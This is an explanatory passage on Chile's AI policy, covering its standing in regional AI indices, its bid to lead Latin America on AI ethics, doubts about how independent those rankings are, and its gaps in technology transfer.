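The best global comparison the ministry had in 2021 was the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index, in which the British consultancy Oxford Insights ranked countries by how prepared their governments were to use AI. Uruguay came 42nd and Chile 47th. The policy's introduction treats this result as a sign of how far behind the region is, since even its top-ranked country came "barely" 42nd. The chapter on ethics gives Chile's second place in Latin America as a reason for the country to take a leading role.

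The ministry also wanted to lead because Latin America had almost no say in the rules for AI. It cited a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, none of which came from Latin America or Africa. In another review, only two of 36 sets of AI principles were Latin American. Because a small country has little influence alone, the Action Plan proposed a regional bloc with more negotiating power, though this too was only a recommendation.

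The next government achieved more on this than the plan had. Etcheverry hosted a forum in Santiago on AI ethics with 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries, and told them the main objective was to create a body that would give the region "a common voice", La Región Hoy reported. The countries were still a long way from negotiating as a bloc.

Chile now does very well in regional AI comparisons. The main one, the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), scores countries on enabling factors such as infrastructure and trained people, on research, development and adoption, and on governance. The person interviewed by El Sur in December 2024 said the latest results put Chile at the front of the region. In a release from the finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda), the Inter-American Development Bank's representative in Chile also called the country a regional leader in AI, crediting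 its strategic vision, infrastructure and talent.

Neither judge is fully independent. CENIA, a Chilean centre partly funded by Chilean public money, produces ILIA with the UN commission ECLAC. The index's three headings also closely resemble the three parts of Chile's own policy, which makes Chile likely to score well. The development bank was a partner in the Action Plan, which lists it as jointly responsible for a project on the ethical use of algorithms. None of this shows that the results are wrong. ECLAC has no obvious reason to favour Chile, and the Oxford index ranked the country second in the region before ILIA existed.

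According to Atkinson, ILIA shows that Chile is well placed in research but weak in other areas, such as innovation and technology transfer (turning research results into products and companies). He also pointed out that Chile ranked 72nd of 133 countries on an index of economic complexity, which measures how varied and sophisticated a country's products are. An economy that sells mostly copper, fruit and fish has fewer companies that need AI researchers, which helps explain why so few people with doctorates work in business.

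Leading the region is also a modest achievement by world standards. The policy cited Stanford University figures showing that Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for less than 5% of the world's AI publications, less than 2% of citations and less than 1% of patents. The interviewee in El Sur conceded that Europe, the United States and Asian countries were ahead in supercomputers.

Torrealba identified the same weakness as Atkinson, though she was speaking about science as a whole. In her May 2023 lecture she said that Chile needed "much more ambitious" action to turn scientific knowledge into public well-being, and that technology transfer was still one of the challenges. According to El Sur, she thought companies founded on scientific research were one of the most powerful ways to turn that knowledge into well-being. The Action Plan also covered such companies. It listed a register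 of successful cases as confirmed for 2021, but most other support, such as investor meetings and coaching by experienced founders, was only recommended.
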